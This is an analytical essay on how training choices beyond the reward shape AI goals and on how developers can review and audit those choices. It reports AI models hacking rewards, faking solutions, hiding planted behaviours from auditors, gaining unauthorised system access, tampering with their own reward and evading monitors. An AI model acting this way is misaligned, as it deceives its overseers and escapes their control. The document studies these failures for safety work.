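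Goals can depend on reward and environment together, but Byrnes's work suggests that the reward matters more than the recipe. Byrnes argues that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, an agent will correctly learn that breaking rules without getting caught is rewarded. Better demonstrations or a better task order might delay this lesson, but they wouldn't make it false. Experiments are consistent with this view, since the recipe had its clearest effects on goals where the reward left a choice open.

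### Which choices count

If the whole training process counts as the specification, it is hard to see what to leave out. The type of network probably explains why Brown and Young's agents favoured shape over colour, and random seeds changed which object other agents preferred. But a specification that included the seed, the processor and the software version would be of little use.

A narrower criterion would count a training choice as goal-relevant if changing it, while the nominal reward stays the same, predictably changes which options the agent favours among those that training never scored differently. Such options exist in CoinRun, whose reward function was correct for a moved coin but was never applied to one in training, and in the lava world, whose reward function had no sensible value for lava.

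In principle, developers can test this by training several copies of the agent with each setting, using different seeds, and comparing their choices in the same new situations. Suppose ten copies with one setting choose red objects 70% of the time on average, and ten with the other choose them 40% of the time. If copies with the same setting typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, the standard error of the 30-point difference is about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If they differ by 40 points, the standard error is about 18 and the result is unclear. The copies also need to be about equally capable.

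The evidence shows that length pressure affects traits in other tasks, but not yet that it is goal-relevant. Lamparth and colleagues found a repeatable shift towards confident answers, but the learned reward already responded to tone, so it had not left tone open. Erratic diabetes predictions also followed training with length targets. The reward never covered these predictions, but they did not shift consistently towards any new outcome.

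The test no longer applies if a developer counts the length penalty as part of the nominal reward, because changing the penalty then changes the nominal reward. The agent receives only the total, so the distinction between the penalty and the nominal reward exists only in the developer's description.

Task order meets the criterion in some settings. In the mazes, it predictably changed the agent's preferences when the two goals shared a feature, but made little difference otherwise. The criterion therefore applies to a particular change in a particular set-up, not to task order in general.

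The random seed does not count as part of the goal specification. Changing it can reverse an agent's preference, but nobody can tell which preference a seed will produce without running the training, and the result doesn't predict what the seed will do with another network or task. However, if a company trains twenty copies with different seeds and releases the one that does best on its tests, that choice could count, because a different test would predictably lead the company to release models with different preferences.

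Network type would probably meet the criterion, and some readers may therefore think the criterion is too generous. It seems better to accept the result, because if one kind of network reliably makes agents favour shape over colour, anyone who wants to predict their choices should know about it. The objection that everything would count is then partly right, since a great deal would count, though not everything.

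The word "predictably" is more problematic. Before OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, hardly anyone could have predicted that rewarding a playful style would increase those mentions in other settings. But the reward was already causing the effect before the company discovered the link. It is more sensible to ask whether the effect would recur if developers repeated the training, and to consider whether they could have foreseen it only when assigning blame.

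Changing one thing at a time can also miss influences that have the same effect. Suppose a model's demonstrations and its documents would each be enough to make it honest about failed tasks. Removing only one would change nothing, so neither would pass the test, but removing both would change the model's behaviour. Developers would have to test combinations, and the recipe's seven parts have 128 combinations even with only two settings each.

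A choice can pass the test without being a statement of what the designers want. The style reward helped cause the references to goblins, but nobody had asked for goblins. It would be odd to say that OpenAI had specified them, though an explanation of where they came from should include the style reward. The definition of a goal specification used here covers both choices that determine what an agent pursues and choices meant to determine it, and it is clearest to keep the two apart. The stated specification is the designers' account of what they want, in a document, a reward function or both. The effective specification is the reward together with the choices that pass the test. A developer needs the stated specification to decide whether an agent's goal is the right one, and the effective specification to work out how the agent got that goal and what might change it.

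### How far the influence is unacknowledged

Some developers know that the training recipe affects an agent's goals. Anthropic trains Claude on documents and reasoned examples to form its character, and uses instructions to stop cheating in training from spreading to other behaviour. DeepMind deliberately kept AlphaStar close to human play. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists finishing training on high-quality examples of aligned behaviour among the ways to encourage intended motivations. It is therefore out of date, at least for some companies, to call the effect of demonstrations, documents and instructions on goals "unacknowledged".

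The theory has never ignored the environment or the discount, and Silver and colleagues put both into the definition of the problem. But people who define the problem this way may still give only the reward function when asked what the agent is for. Sorg and colleagues remarked in 2010 that researchers seldom asked whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's.

The description fits better where a choice is made for an ordinary technical reason, such as saving money or speeding up learning. The discount factor may be a default setting, and the share of unusual levels may simply be what the level generator produces. Neither looks like a decision about goals. Similarly, an engineer who sets a time limit may see no reason to consult the people who write the constitution.

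Deliberate choices can have unintended effects. The researchers who wrote documents presenting reward hacking as useful wanted to limit the harm from cheating, but the model trained on them became more misaligned. The researchers knew that documents can shape a model's character, but they couldn't predict from that what these documents would do.

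## How the choices could be reviewed and audited

The researchers whose documents about reward hacking backfired detected the problem by also training models without the documents and scoring both groups on the same measures of misconduct. A developer could check other parts of the training recipe in much the same way. Companies already do some of this, though often only after something has gone wrong.

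### From the first record to the finished model

A review starts with a record of every part of the recipe that gives its setting, its purpose, when it changed and who can explain it. The record should include default settings, because a default time limit affects the agent's horizon as much as a deliberately chosen one. The developer should also save a copy of the model before each change so that they can go back to it.

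The record should name the tests that must stay out of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains why (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning). If training rewards or penalises something that developers meant only to measure, the measurement can become badly misleading. For example, penalising the cheating that monitors catch may teach a model to cheat in ways they miss.

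Next, the reviewer predicts side effects. It helps to work out first whether the part changes which policy is best or only influences the choice between equally good policies. In theory, a potential-based shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged, though Bahrpeyma notes that rescaling the rewards can affect this guarantee. The reviewer then lists behaviours that the nominal reward scores equally and considers which of them the part would make easier or more common. Each prediction needs a number so that it can be proved wrong.

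The developer then tests the part for goal-relevance by comparing copies of the agent trained with it to copies trained without it, or with it at a different point in the run.

During training, the developer measures named traits at each saved checkpoint. Soubki and colleagues argue for this kind of monitoring throughout reward optimisation. Tracking many traits can produce false alarms, though. Checking 20 traits at 10 checkpoints takes 200 comparisons, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give about 10 alarms even if no trait had changed. Repeating the test on fresh samples after each alarm would cut the expected number of false alarms to 0.5.

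Finally, auditors test the finished model, including in situations unlike its training. Ideally, one team has the record of training choices and another doesn't, since people who have read it may look only for the effects it leads them to expect.

### A length penalty added late in training

Suppose a company is training a model to write code and analyse data. After 8,000 of 10,000 planned updates, the model's answers are good but long, and an engineer proposes subtracting 0.05 from the reward for every thousand tokens. These numbers are invented.

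The record states the purpose of the change, to cut the median response from 12,000 tokens to 8,000. It also describes the nominal reward, which is 1 if the answer passes a program's checks and 0 otherwise. The checks do not cover whether the model warns the user that some data were missing. The company saves the model at update 8,000 and postpones other changes until it has finished the comparison.

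The penalty grows with response length, so it is not potential-based and can change the best policy. A warning about missing data takes about 40 tokens, so it now incurs a penalty of 0.002 and earns no reward.

Suppose the model currently gives this warning 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If training also includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, the formula for the best policy multiplies those odds by

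$$e^{-0.002/0.001} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

The new odds are about 0.2 to 1, so the model would give the warning only 17% of the time.

Even that estimate could be too optimistic, depending on how the program scales rewards. Some versions of GRPO divide the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt by the standard deviation of those rewards. Two correct answers of 8,000 and 10,000 tokens earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, which scale to +1 and −1. The rewards for a correct answer and a wrong one of equal length also scale to +1 and −1. When all the answers to a prompt are correct, these versions therefore reward brevity as strongly as they would otherwise reward correctness.

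The company now trains three versions from the saved model for the remaining 2,000 updates, with three copies of each. One has no penalty, one has the proposed penalty, and one has a penalty that counts the reasoning but not the final answer, where warnings appear. A model could avoid this last penalty by moving its reasoning into the final answer, so the company also measures the final answer's length.

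It also names three traits in advance:

- warning about missing data
- running tests before answering
- expressing more confidence than its accuracy justifies

The last trait is on the list because a length penalty increased expressed confidence in an earlier experiment. The company measures all three traits every 200 updates, on tasks unlike those in training, such as summarising a budget with blank rows. Before seeing any results, it decides to accept a penalty only if the model meets the length target, solves as many tasks as it does without the penalty, and its rate of giving warnings falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

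| Result after 10,000 updates | No penalty | Penalty on everything | Penalty on reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in tokens | 12,300 | 7,600 | 7,900 |
| Tasks solved | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Warns about missing data | 58% | 31% | 55% |

The company rejects the original penalty, although it would have passed a review of length and task scores alone. The version that penalises only reasoning looks acceptable, but the evidence is inconclusive. With 1,200 test answers per version, the 3-point difference in warnings has a standard error of about 2 points, so the real loss could exceed 5 points. Four times as many answers would halve the standard error, but differences between the three copies would remain.

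If the company adopts this version, it should keep measuring warnings and ask auditors who don't know about the penalty to test the finished model. All nine copies shared their first 8,000 updates, so the comparison can't show what introducing the penalty earlier would have done. Finding out would take new runs from the start, probably with a smaller model.

### Documents that ask for part of this

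Proposals for such records predate today's language-model agents. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) recommended that designers of reinforcement-learning systems document in advance what the system would optimise and what feedback it would receive. These Reward Reports would set out the system's intended and actual performance, complementing model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) developed the proposal into a document that designers update as their choices change. For a language model, it would need entries for pre-training documents, demonstrations and training instructions as well as the reward.

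Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2021 that developers write a "training story" for a model. The training goal describes the kind of model they want, how it should make decisions, and why it would be safe. The training rationale explains why the training process should produce that model rather than another. A rationale for CoinRun might have read "the agent will learn to get the coin because we reward it for getting the coin", which doesn't explain why the agent wouldn't learn to go right instead. Writing a training story can reveal such gaps before training, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning is correct.

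Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for this information. The requirement has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under this Act or under California's law on frontier AI.

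The annex makes it harder for a provider to have no explanation for its choices. But it could answer the question about optimisation by naming next-token prediction and human preference ratings, which would be accurate without helping anyone predict side effects. The annex requires reasons for the main choices but no comparison with a model trained differently.

A safety case is more demanding. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training. It proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities make AI models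 harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

### What audits can find

Researchers test how well auditing works by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking others to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two such tests with human teams. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden reward-hacking objective. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only prompt the models and read their outputs could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

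Human teams cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

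The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. For some of the tools, the table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| Tools available to the auditor | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Also a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
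| Also transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Also a helper that gets the model to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Also a helper that gets the model to continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made audits worse because the auditor followed false leads. For example, models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. In other cases, the auditor had the right evidence but drew no useful conclusion from it. One tool revealed internal features related to the input and output format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model faked solutions.

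Results depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and learned not to confess by imitating examples. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and whose later training had also penalised confessions. No tool raised success in that group by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. An auditor who knows how a model was trained can therefore better judge how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.

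The recipe can also reveal the behaviour directly. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and the auditor rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When a tool got these models to write user messages, the models invented users from Anthropic, and the auditor then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations. The tool worked by getting the models to reproduce something like their training data, which a reviewer with access to that data could have read instead.

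These percentages measure how often auditors detected a planted behaviour, but not how often they raised false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and an auditor was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise gradually in ordinary training.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with false alarms more directly. They tried to improve Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, but their first two rewards, one for alarming findings and one for identifying a planted behaviour, led to reward hacking, with the auditor manufacturing evidence or stating conclusions it had not established. A reward based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model worked better.

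Rosu and Wang also had to train the auditor on models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low. With half the training devoted to such models, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. The auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives, but this is not a raw rate and cannot be read as a number of false alarms per hundred audits. The auditor also learned to vary one feature of a situation at a time instead of pressing the model to confess, and its skill carried over to AuditBench's models.

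### What developers do now

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most detailed public account of a company reviewing its own training. It followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and it describes several earlier attempts to prevent cheating in training.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. The model had learned this from other tasks whose prompts included a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments (the tasks and the programs that run and grade them).

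By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

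Under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic also tested whether such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

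This experiment comes close to the comparison a review needs, except that Anthropic added the suspect part instead of removing it. It is good evidence that flawed environments can cause broad misconduct in a large model, but weaker evidence about the real incidents, because the experimental model trained on a concentrated set of such environments. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws in its training environments contributed to the incidents but does not consider them the only cause.

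According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both named their reinforcement-learning environments as one source of the problem. OpenAI responded in part by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while the company studied behaviour in smaller runs.

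OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's development into research, internal use and public release. Models stay in sealed environments during research, and internal use involves alignment tests and close monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training runs have no internet connection and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures limit what a misaligned model can do during training, but they do not address which goals training gives it.

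Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own work. Anthropic plans an independent review of the incidents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Outside reviewers would need access to training records and old checkpoints, as well as the finished models, to understand what led to the incidents.

### The case against reviewing the recipe

The most practical objection is the amount of computing required. In the length-penalty example, each of the nine copies repeats a fifth of the run, so together they would take 1.8 times as much computing as the original training. Using a model that needs a tenth of the computing would reduce this to 18% of the original.

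Results from small models do not always hold in larger ones. The Alice and Bob result did, but the benefit of stories about well-behaved AIs mostly did not. A developer could use small models to find the changes most likely to matter, then repeat one or two comparisons at full scale. OpenAI's decision to hold its largest run while it studied smaller ones suggests that this is feasible, at least when the stakes are high enough.

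Testing combinations of the recipe's seven parts need not take all 128 runs either. A standard statistical design covers the seven parts in eight runs. Each part is present in four runs and absent in four, and for any two parts, each of the four combinations of present and absent occurs exactly twice.

This design can reveal influences that removing one part at a time would miss, as when demonstrations and documents are each enough to make a model honest about failed tasks. In that case, the model is honest in all four runs with demonstrations and in only two of the four without them. However, the overlap between demonstrations and documents would make one of the other parts appear to have an effect of the same size. A few more runs could rule this out. Differences between random seeds would also require repeated runs, so eight runs is the minimum.

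Companies also have reasons to keep their training recipes secret. A competitor could copy a good curriculum, and a user who knew exactly how a model had learned to refuse requests might find it easier to get around the refusals. But reviewers can work confidentially. The EU's rules require providers to give their documentation to the authorities on request but don't require them to publish it, and the authorities have to protect trade secrets. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so confidential review works best if they are independent and can publish their conclusions.

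Some disclosure also helps competitors with their safety work. Anthropic based part of its simulation on details OpenAI published about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Companies could share more about faults and their effects without revealing how they train their best models.

A review might also produce paperwork that doesn't help predict anything. This is a serious concern for language models because no existing theory reliably predicts which traits will spread. Approval by a person is not enough, as Anthropic's wrongly dismissed warnings show. Written claims can also be broader than the tests behind them. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that attempts to defeat its monitoring system had covered only one key component.

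Reviewers can test their judgment by recording predictions as probabilities and checking them later. If they give 50 side effects a 20% chance each, about 10 should appear. If 25 appear, the reviewers are too optimistic. If they predict no better than a simple rule such as "nothing will change", the developer should spend the review money on testing instead. In that case, the record would still help trace a problem after someone found it, but it wouldn't justify confidence beforehand.

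The strongest alternative to reviewing training choices is to test only finished models. People interact with the model rather than its training process, and very different training choices could produce equally good behaviour. Testing can also reveal faults that nobody predicted, and outside auditors can do it without learning trade secrets.

This is not enough, because current tests miss too much. Anthropic later assessed its incidents and reported that pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules, but Anthropic still finds the most concerning behaviours hard to identify before release.

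AuditBench's detection rates give a sense of how little a clean result may prove. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a particular hidden behaviour, and that audits never give false alarms. After a clean audit that would detect the behaviour 58% of the time, the remaining chance is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.42}{0.2 \times 0.42 + 0.8} \approx 9.5\%$$

If the audit would detect it only 22% of the time, as in AuditBench's hardest group, the remaining chance is about 16%.

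A finished model also gives little information about what to change. Anthropic could undo Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to an imaginary reviewer because it had saved an earlier checkpoint and could trace the habit to particular environments. With only the finished model, Anthropic could have trained it not to write the notes, but the model might then have stopped writing them while still trying to please a reviewer.
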